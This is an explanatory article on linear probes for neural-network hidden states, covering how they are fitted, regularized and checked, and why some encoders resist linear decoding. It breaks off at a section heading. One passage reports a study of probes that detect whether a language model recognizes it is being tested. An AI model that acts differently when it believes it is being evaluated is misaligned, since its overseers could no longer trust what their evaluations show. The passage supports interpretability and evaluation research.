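# Linear probes, and why some encoders' latent states resist linear decoding of semantic concepts

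## What is a linear probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network, while the network stays fixed. It tests whether a weighted sum of that activity recovers some property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Probes take little compute to fit and are easy to compare across networks, and for about a decade they have been a standard test of what a network's internal activity contains. They sometimes fail on networks whose behaviour plainly depends on the property being tested.

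### Encoders, hidden states and concepts

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. The vector an encoder computes for an input at a given layer and position is a hidden state, often called a latent state in work on robotics and prediction.

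Position matters because many encoders split the input into pieces and produce a vector for each one. In a language model, each piece is a token, which is a word or part of a word. In a vision transformer, a common kind of image encoder, each piece is a patch, which is a small square of the image, and there is often one more vector that summarises the whole image.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes LeWM, a small world model, which is a system that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. Its encoder has 12 layers and about five million parameters. The encoder divides each 224-by-224-pixel video frame into 256 patches and outputs a single vector of 192 numbers for the whole frame. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers before training, so researchers need a probe to interpret them.

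A concept is a property of the input that people can label. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call it a "feature", as much of the literature does, and treat it as a function that assigns a number to every input. For example, the function could assign 1 if a text is about dogs and 0 if not, or a graded value for how positive the text's tone is. Under this definition, the value depends only on the input, so a concept exists whether or not any network has learned it.

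### The probe itself

Write h for a hidden state with d coordinates, h₁ to h_d. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate, collected in a vector w, and one constant b. It computes

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

For a yes/no concept, the probe predicts yes if this score is positive and no otherwise. For a graded concept, the score itself is the prediction. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the errors on a set of labelled examples.

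The usual measure for yes/no concepts is accuracy, the share of examples the probe classifies correctly. For graded concepts it is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the concept, so a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. An R² near 1 means, as *PhysSAE* (2026) puts it, that the concept is almost an exact linear function of the hidden state. R² has no lower limit, and a probe that extrapolates badly can produce enormous negative values. For this reason, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of objects and of the robot's wrist, reports every value below −1 as −1.

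Suppose an encoder turns each picture into just two numbers, and five pictures come with labels for "contains a dog". The weights w = (1, 1) and the constant b = −4 give these scores:

| Picture | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Dog? | Score h₁ + h₂ − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | yes | 1 |
| B | (4, 1) | yes | 1 |
| C | (3, 3) | yes | 2 |
| D | (2, 1) | no | −1 |
| E | (1, 2) | no | −1 |

All five signs are correct. On a graph, the probe is the line h₁ + h₂ = 4, with the dogs above it and the other two pictures below. A cut-off on either coordinate alone would misclassify at least one picture, because D has a larger h₁ than A, and E has a larger h₂ than B. With 192 coordinates, the arithmetic is the same, but the line becomes a flat surface of 191 dimensions.

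If we add a sixth picture, F, with no dog in it and a hidden state of (6, 6), no line can put C on one side and D, E and F on the other, because C lies on the line segment between F and the midpoint of D and E. A linear probe can now classify at most five of the six pictures correctly. The two numbers still determine the answer, since a picture contains a dog exactly when h₁ + h₂ is between 4 and 9, but a linear probe can't apply this rule because it has only one cut-off and the rule needs two.

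### Why restrict the probe to a weighted sum?

A more flexible probe would have handled picture F, but flexible probes can compute the concept themselves. A large neural network trained on raw pixels will learn to detect dogs without any encoder. A weighted sum can compute very little, so when it succeeds, most of the computation must have happened before the probe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a well-known example from linguistics. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning kept their probe for sentence structure linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself.

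Another reason is that the network's next layer, like the probe, starts by computing weighted sums. If a weighted sum recovers a concept from one layer, a single unit in the next layer can respond to that concept. Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility, and they quote an earlier argument by Elhage and colleagues that a concept stored nonlinearly would not be available "in a single step". That argument is sound for a single step, but a deep network has many, so later layers can still use a concept that takes two or three more layers to compute.

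### Where probes came from

The method and its name go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image classifier and compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine. The probes took measurements without affecting the network. Each probe computed one weighted sum per label and converted the sums into probabilities with the softmax function. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Alain and Bengio were reluctant to use probes with several layers, partly because those lose this guarantee.

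They were interested in an apparent contradiction. A layer can only work with what the previous layer passes on, so information about the input can shrink from layer to layer but never grow. In symbols, if X determines Y and Y determines Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the mutual information between two quantities. Yet probes on deeper layers were more accurate. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, around 77% halfway through the network, and 31% at the deepest block they probed.

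Alain and Bengio explained that a probe measures how easy information is to use, not how much of it there is. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains more information, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to run from the lion. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the hidden states just before it to become linearly separable. The training objective doesn't require this of earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio wrote that separability arises there only as a by-product.

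Two smaller results from the same paper are still useful. In a network for handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score doesn't prove that the network learned anything. In a deliberately oversized 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, although the network as a whole was training normally.

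Since then, researchers have come to use probes less to take measurements and more to judge whether a model represents a variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes the now popular practice of fitting a probe and declaring a variable "represented" if R² is high, and argues that this test is too permissive. Concluding from a low score that a concept is missing is at least as unreliable. The textbook-style *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

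### A good encoder with a bad probe score

LeWorldModel contains a clear example in TwoRoom, a very simple test environment where a red dot has to travel from one room to another through a single door. The paper compares its own model, LeWM, with two other world models, DINO-WM and PLDM. DINO-WM takes its hidden states from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, and keeps that encoder frozen. PLDM, like LeWM, trains its encoder on recordings of the environment.

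DINO-WM plans best here, with a success rate of 100% in *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), compared with 97% for PLDM and 87% for LeWM. *FIRM-WM* (2026) reran the released LeWM model on its own trials and got 89%. But a linear probe predicts the dot's position less accurately from DINO-WM's hidden states than from those of the other two models. Its predictions for DINO-WM have a mean squared error of 0.488 and a correlation of 0.824 with the true position. For LeWM the figures are 0.008 and 0.996, and PLDM matches them.

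When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the correlation for DINO-WM rose to 0.999, so its hidden states did contain the dot's position. The planner doesn't need the dot's coordinates. It tries out sequences of actions, predicts the hidden state each would lead to, and chooses the one that ends nearest to the hidden state of the goal image. Distances between hidden states can guide that search well even if no weighted sum gives the position. However, the comparison does not isolate the encoder, since the three systems also differ in how they predict, and LeWorldModel attributes LeWM's weaker planning to something other than its representation.

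The same gap can occur in an ordinary classifier. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that a network can score high on its training data while its final-layer representation has poor linear structure.

Sometimes a linear probe does poorly because of how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed a language model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The two labellings carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is. But the current player's stones are black on black's turns and white on white's, and a single weighted sum cannot compute that reversal.

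### Two words that often serve as explanations: "dense" and "rotated"

People often explain a probe's failure by saying that the encoder's representation is "dense", or that it is "rotated" relative to the concepts they care about. "Dense" has at least three largely unrelated meanings in this literature.

It can mean that one concept is spread over many coordinates. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) contrasts a local code, which uses one dimension per concept, with a distributed code, which uses several. "Dog" in the five-picture example has a distributed code, because finding it takes both coordinates. Distributed codes may well be the usual case. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a long disagreement over whether single neurons align with concepts any better than arbitrary directions do, and assumes that concepts correspond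 to arbitrary directions.

"Dense" can also mean that many concepts are active at once. A photograph of a busy street contains dogs, bicycles, shop signs and wet asphalt, and each may add something to the same hidden state. This matters most under superposition, when an encoder stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The word also describes single units that are active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) uses it this way for the units of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions. The two uses are linked because the more often each concept is active, the more concepts are active on the average input. If 1,000 concepts are each active on 5% of inputs, the average input has 50 of them active.

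In computer vision, "dense" usually refers to position. The "dense features" of *DINOv3* (2025), an image encoder, are its separate output vectors for all the patches of an image. Linear probes applied to each patch vector do well at marking out objects and estimating depth. Probing is harder when the label describes the whole image and the evidence for it is spread across patches, because the patch vectors must be merged before a probe can use them. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) links this spread to the weak probe scores of masked-image encoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) describes an attentive probe that addresses the problem by learning how much weight to give each patch.

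Rotating the hidden states means multiplying each one by the same orthogonal matrix, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged. If the five hidden states were dots on a transparent sheet over graph paper, turning the sheet about the origin would change their coordinates on the paper but not their arrangement. After an eighth of a turn clockwise, the three dog pictures sit at horizontal positions of about 3.5, 3.5 and 4.2, and the two other pictures both sit at about 2.1. The horizontal coordinate alone now separates the dogs from the other pictures. Turning the sheet back spreads the concept over two coordinates again.

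*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows a trained encoder whose hidden states are approximately a rotation of the true joint settings of the system it was trained on. Straight paths through those settings stay nearly straight in the hidden states, because rotation keeps straight lines straight.

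## How is a linear probe trained and checked?

A probe's score depends on how researchers train the probe as well as on the encoder. A badly set regularization penalty can hide a concept that is linearly decodable, and careless labels can make the probe appear to find a concept that is absent. A low score is therefore weak evidence about "dense" or "rotated" representations until the reader knows how researchers obtained it.

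### Inputs and labels

Researchers first collect inputs with known labels, run them through the frozen encoder and save the hidden states. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes/no datasets assembled in this way. Their labels record facts such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another.

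The labels should not be predictable from irrelevant features of the input. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) probed language models for the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". For the false statements, they sampled countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other. They also added negated statements. For statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned to the text was 0.95 in the plain versions and −0.89 in the negated ones. A probe that tracked probability instead of truth would fail on one of the two sets.

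The examples then go into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Examples that share material belong in the same set. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses pairs of texts with the same question and opposite answers, and keeps each pair in one set so that the probe is never tested on a question from its training set. For images, the shared material is often the background. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trains some of its probes on scenes from two simulated towns and tests them on a third.

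### Layer, position and scale

A network with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states for every token, and a concept may be readable in only some of them. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models read descriptions of a viewer turning left and right, and probes tested for the direction the viewer ended up facing. In a 28-layer model, that direction became more readable over the first 20 layers and less so over the last eight, so a probe on the final layer alone would have underestimated what the model had encoded.

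Most researchers therefore fit a probe at every layer and keep the layer that does best on the validation set. Choosing by test score would overstate the probe's performance, because the best of 32 noisy scores is usually higher than that layer's true score. A layer fixed in advance can also work well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used a layer at about 44% of each model's depth. It measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Averaged over concepts, the chosen layer's AUC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in all three models.

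Language-model probes usually use the hidden state of the last token, since each token in these models can draw only on those before it. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark at the end of the statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Other researchers take the average or maximum of each coordinate across tokens, or train an attentive probe to weight the tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated their labels better than the maximum did, for both concepts they compared and in all three models.

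Before fitting the probe, many researchers subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They compute both from the training set only and apply them unchanged to the validation and test sets. This rescaling doesn't affect whether a linear probe can separate the classes, because the probe's weights and constant can undo it, but it does change which weights the penalty discourages.

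### Three ways to choose the weights

Let yᵢ be +1 if example i has the concept and −1 if not, and let hᵢ be its hidden state. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses w and b to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first term is small when the scores have the right signs and are far from zero. The second term penalizes large weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers report the inverse strength, C, so a small C means a strong penalty. No formula gives the solution directly, but a computer can approach it step by step.

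Ridge regression uses squared errors and also works for graded concepts. After centring, it minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

and it has a closed-form solution,

w = (HᵀH/n + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy/n,

where H is the table of hidden states with one example per row, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix.

The difference of means is simpler still. It takes the average hidden state μ₊ of the positive examples and the average μ₋ of the negative ones, and sets

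w = μ₊ − μ₋.

This method has no penalty and pays no attention to how the coordinates vary together.

Sadeghi and Becker connect these methods with a single formula. Write Δμ for the difference of means and Σ for the within-class covariance, which records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, among examples with the same label. The formula is

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

As λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means, Δμ. As λ falls to zero, w approaches Σ⁻¹Δμ, the direction of linear discriminant analysis, if Σ is invertible. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) shows that ridge regression on +1/−1 labels gives the same direction as discriminant analysis with the same penalty, if the two classes are balanced and centred. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also gives Σ⁻¹Δμ if both classes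 are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is unlimited data.

So with enough data of that kind, logistic and ridge regression give w the same direction. The difference of means also gives this direction when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each class, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity and changes only the length of w.

The difference of means and logistic regression give different directions when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another concept that varies independently in the data. The difference of means points along the truth direction, so its score changes whenever the other concept does. Logistic regression learns a direction tilted away from the truth direction to cancel that interference.

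Tilting a probe's direction away from the difference of means usually helps on data like the training set. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probes a model for whether it will obey the user or the system prompt when the two conflict. Peak balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected version. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they probed a small Gemma model for whether its answers to trivia questions were correct. Their validation AUCs were 0.66 for the difference of means, 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.77 for discriminant analysis.

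A tilt in the probe's direction that helps on one dataset can hurt on another where the concepts are correlated differently. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical statements. The difference of means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.070 AUC on the writing style furthest from the textbooks.

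### Choosing the penalty

A small example shows how much the penalty can matter. Suppose an encoder gives each picture two numbers. The first is the picture's brightness relative to the average, and the second is the same brightness plus 1 if the picture contains a dog, or minus 1 if it doesn't. Four training pictures, two bright (+2) and two dark (−2), have these hidden states:

- with a dog: (2, 3) and (−2, −1)
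- without a dog: (2, 1) and (−2, −3)

The concept is perfectly readable, because h₂ − h₁ is 1 for every dog and −1 for every other picture. For ridge regression, HᵀH/n has the rows (4, 4) and (4, 5), and Hᵀy/n is (0, 1). The closed form then gives

w = (−4, 4 + λ) / (λ² + 9λ + 4).

With λ = 0.01, the weights are about (−0.98, 0.98). With λ = 20, they are about (−0.007, 0.041). Here are the scores for four new pictures with brightness +3 or −3:

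| Validation picture | Hidden state | Label | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, dog | (3, 4) | +1 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Dark, dog | (−3, −2) | +1 | 0.97 | −0.06 |
| Bright, no dog | (3, 2) | −1 | −0.97 | 0.06 |
| Dark, no dog | (−3, −4) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy | | | 100% | 50% |
| R² | | | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The probe needs two large opposing weights to cancel brightness, and at λ = 20 the penalty prevents them. The resulting probe is close to the difference of means, (0, 2), which uses only the second coordinate and mostly picks up brightness. Its accuracy is at chance and its R² is near zero, so someone who tried only λ = 20 might well conclude that the encoder doesn't represent dogs. With any λ below 2, the probe classifies all four validation pictures correctly. The final score should come from a third set. On four test pictures with brightness +5 or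 −5, the probe classifies all four correctly with λ = 0.01, but only two with λ = 20.

This mistake is easy to make with real encoders, because their hidden states differ greatly in scale. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. In their formula, λ = 1 would far outweigh the covariance in the first model and have almost no effect in the second. They therefore express λ as a multiple of each model's average variance. Standardizing the coordinates serves the same purpose. It also helps within a single model, because a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to affect the score, and the penalty would otherwise shrink that weight.

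Researchers usually try many penalties, spaced by factors of about ten, and keep the one whose probe scores best on held-out data. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the training examples into k parts, fits the probe k times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They used six folds for datasets of 13 to 128 examples and a single 80/20 split for larger ones.

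The exact choice among good settings seldom matters. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) searched over all layers, two kinds of hidden state and eleven penalties. For each of its two models, 40 combinations were practically tied on validation data, and the choice among them made little difference on other datasets.

A selected penalty at the edge of the tested range deserves more suspicion. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of encoders for brain recordings, 45 of 120 selected probes used the strongest or weakest penalty tested. As the paper points out, this doesn't show that a better value lies outside the range. Researchers should still test a wider range before reporting that a concept is missing.

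### Few examples, many coordinates

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 sentences each. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect training score is uninformative. Held-out accuracy is still informative, but many directions fit the training data equally well. To test how much the direction depended on the sample, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and counted the original direction as stable if the refitted directions' average cosine similarity to it exceeded 0.8.

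With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so discriminant analysis needs a penalty. Logistic regression has no unique solution when a line separates the training classes perfectly, because larger weights always reduce the loss. If we add a penalty and shrink it towards zero, the fitted direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

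Mai and Liao analyzed how limited data increases a linear classifier's error when two normally distributed classes share a covariance. Without a regularization penalty, the fitted weights point in the right direction on average for any of the usual loss functions, and the additional errors come from random scatter around that direction. A penalty reduces the scatter but adds some bias. They also proved that squared error gives the lowest classification error in this setting, with or without a well-chosen penalty. This is a good argument for ridge regression even when the labels are yes/no.

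With enough data, a researcher can rule out this kind of noise as the reason for a low score. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 training examples per coordinate, and adding a penalty to their discriminant analysis changed almost nothing. A small neural network still did better on the same hidden states, and on Gemma its validation AUC was 0.81 against 0.77. They concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal.

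### Rare concepts

For a rare concept, the number of positive examples matters more than the total. The variance of a difference of means is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 1,000 examples, that sum is 0.004 if they are split evenly and 0.021, about five times as large, if only 50 are positive. Many researchers balance the training set by dropping examples of the common class, which loses little because most of the variance comes from the rare class.

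Accuracy is a poor measure when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a dog. A probe that always answers no is 99% accurate. A probe that finds 90 of the dogs and wrongly flags 5% of the other photographs is only about 95% accurate, even though it has learned something about dogs. AUC ranks the two correctly, giving the first probe 0.5 and the second at least 0.85. It also does not depend on the cut-off, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues used it throughout.

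However, AUC doesn't show how often a detector's positive predictions are wrong. The second probe has a precision of 15%, meaning that only 15% of the 585 photographs it flags contain a dog. Average precision summarizes precision over all cut-offs, and for random scores it is roughly the concept's share of the data, here 0.01. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes language models for events later in a story, uses average precision to choose the layer.

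### Baselines and control tasks

A probe can score well on test data for reasons other than what the encoder learned in training. To check for this, the random-weights baseline runs the same probe on the same architecture before the encoder is trained. Training can explain only the gap between the trained and untrained scores. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network showed why this baseline is needed, and vision transformers need it too.

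Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Bhandari and colleagues shuffled the test labels 1,000 times and counted how often the AUC was at least as high as with the real labels. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) trains a probe on shuffled labels at every layer, using the same cross-validation folds as the real probe. Shuffling guards against luck and leaks in the procedure. It can't detect whether a probe uses wording as a shortcut for the concept, because it breaks the labels' link to both.

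Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a sterner test. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The encoder cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

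selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it was also far better at memorizing. The linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right, so even a linear probe can learn a task by itself. Shrinking the probes barely reduced their accuracy and made them more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help the neural networks.

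Trained and untrained networks also differed much more in selectivity than in accuracy. Selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe's accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on the untrained network relied mostly on recognizing words, which was harder in the trained layer. They also cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

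*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control task seems misleading. Its method, which has the language model itself produce the tags, scored 74% on the control task and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, which penalizes the probe for its own complexity.

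These objections are stronger against neural-network probes than against linear ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a basic check. Recent work adapts control tasks to the shortcut a probe is most likely to use in each case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when the researchers insert it into another run. States from early positions help more often than states from late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore built controls by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

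### Removing shortcuts from the data

Bhandari and colleagues designed their labels to control for shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the added word nor the answer's length or style was enough to predict the label. They compared neural-network probes trained on these balanced labels with probes trained to predict correctness directly. The direct probes did better on familiar trivia questions in two of three models, but the balanced probes did better in five of six tests on new datasets. This is consistent with the direct probes having relied on shortcuts, although the difference could also come from the two kinds of probe using different tokens.

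Researchers who can't remove a shortcut should at least measure how well it predicts the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, surface features of the prompts predict the outcome with a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. The best probe reaches 0.97, so its gain is about 17 points over that baseline rather than 47 points over chance.

The difference of means needs such checks too, although it involves no iterative fitting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a language model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average hidden state on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. Directions from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different wordings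 had only 0.37. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording.

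## Under what conditions can a linear probe read a concept?

However well it is trained, a linear probe can read a concept only if some weighted sum of the hidden state's values predicts it. Whether such a sum exists depends on how the hidden states are arranged, and for yes/no concepts there is a necessary and sufficient condition.

### Separating two groups of points

A linear probe can classify every example correctly if and only if the convex hulls of the positive and negative hidden states share no point. The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

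If a probe scores every positive example above zero and every negative example below zero, the same is true of every point in their respective hulls, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. The hulls therefore can't share a point. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, let p in the positive hull and q in the negative hull be the closest pair of points. The flat surface halfway between them, at right angles to the line from q to p, separates the hulls, because if either hull reached it, some other pair of points would be closer. The direction w = p − q therefore works as a probe, and it leaves the widest possible gap between the hulls.

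In the six-picture example, the hidden state of dog picture C is the average of the hidden states of the three pictures without dogs, so it lies in both hulls.

The condition is strict, since one mislabelled example can make the hulls overlap while a probe still gets 99% of the others right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure how badly it fails. They consider every flat boundary that keeps all of one class on the same side, choose the one that lets in the fewest examples of the other class, and compute

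1 − (number let in) / (size of the protected class).

A value of 1 means the classes are separable. For the six pictures, any boundary that puts all three dogs on one side also puts at least one other picture there, so the value is 2/3. Any boundary that puts all three other pictures on one side also puts at least two dogs there, so the value is 1/3.

Wei and colleagues also prove that this value stays the same under any one-to-one linear map, with or without a shift. Such a map preserves weighted averages, so hulls that met still meet. A layer therefore can't make an inseparable concept separable without its nonlinear function.

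### Exclusive-or

The standard example of an inseparable concept is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two properties is present. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each recording one property as 0 or 1. The positive examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so their convex hulls meet.

Algebra also shows that no linear probe can work here. The positive examples require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The negative examples require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

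The best line classifies three of the four points correctly. Ridge regression does worse when the four points are equally common, because neither coordinate then correlates with the label. The fitted weights and R² are both zero, even though the hidden state completely determines the label.

The failed Othello probes faced this problem. A stone is black if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player whose turn it is is white. Colour is therefore the negated exclusive-or (XNOR) of ownership and turn, so a network can represent both linearly and still have no linear direction for colour.

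Adding one nonlinear unit lets a linear probe read the concept. Let u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. Then h₁ + h₂ − 2u is 1 for both positive examples and 0 for both negative ones. A linear probe can therefore fail to read a concept at one layer but read it perfectly at the next.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

For graded concepts and for many concepts at once, Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The vector z = (z₁, …, z_m) lists the values of m concepts for an input.

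Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by its concept's value:

h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m = Az.

The vector aᵢ is the representation direction of concept i, and the matrix A has these vectors as its columns. (Garg and colleagues write f where this formula has h.)

Linear accessibility means that there are probe directions b₁, …, b_m, the columns of a matrix B, such that every entry of Bᵀh is within a tolerance ε of the true value:

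|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε for every concept i and every input in a chosen set.

The first definition concerns how the encoder builds the hidden state, and the second concerns what someone can recover from it. If the first holds, substituting it into the second gives

bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + … + z_m(bᵢ · a_m).

The reading is accurate if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the other products are close to 0. Each of those other products is the interference from one other concept. The formula places no condition on the angle between two representation directions.

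An encoder can represent concepts linearly without making them accessible to a probe. Suppose it stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "bicycle" and (1, 1) for "rain". A picture with a dog and a bicycle then has the hidden state (1, 1), the same as a picture with only rain, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

Now suppose that at most one of the three is present in any picture, with a value from 0 to 1. The rule max(0, h₁ − h₂) gives the value of "dog" exactly. A weighted sum cannot, because its response to rain must equal its response to a dog plus its response to a bicycle. At full value, the correct responses are 0 for rain, 1 for a dog and 0 for a bicycle, and any choice of weights misses at least one of these by a third or more. Yes/no detection is easier, since h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5 only if a dog is clearly present.

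Accessibility doesn't guarantee linear representation either. If the hidden state is (z, z²) for a single concept z, the weights (1, 0) recover z exactly, but the hidden state follows a parabola rather than a straight line as z goes from −1 to 1. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that high-dimensional networks, including random ones, can produce readable concepts in this way.

(z, z²) becomes a linear representation once z² is included in the list of concepts, so a claim of linear representation means little until someone specifies that list. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the concept and dataset.

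### When concepts do not outnumber dimensions

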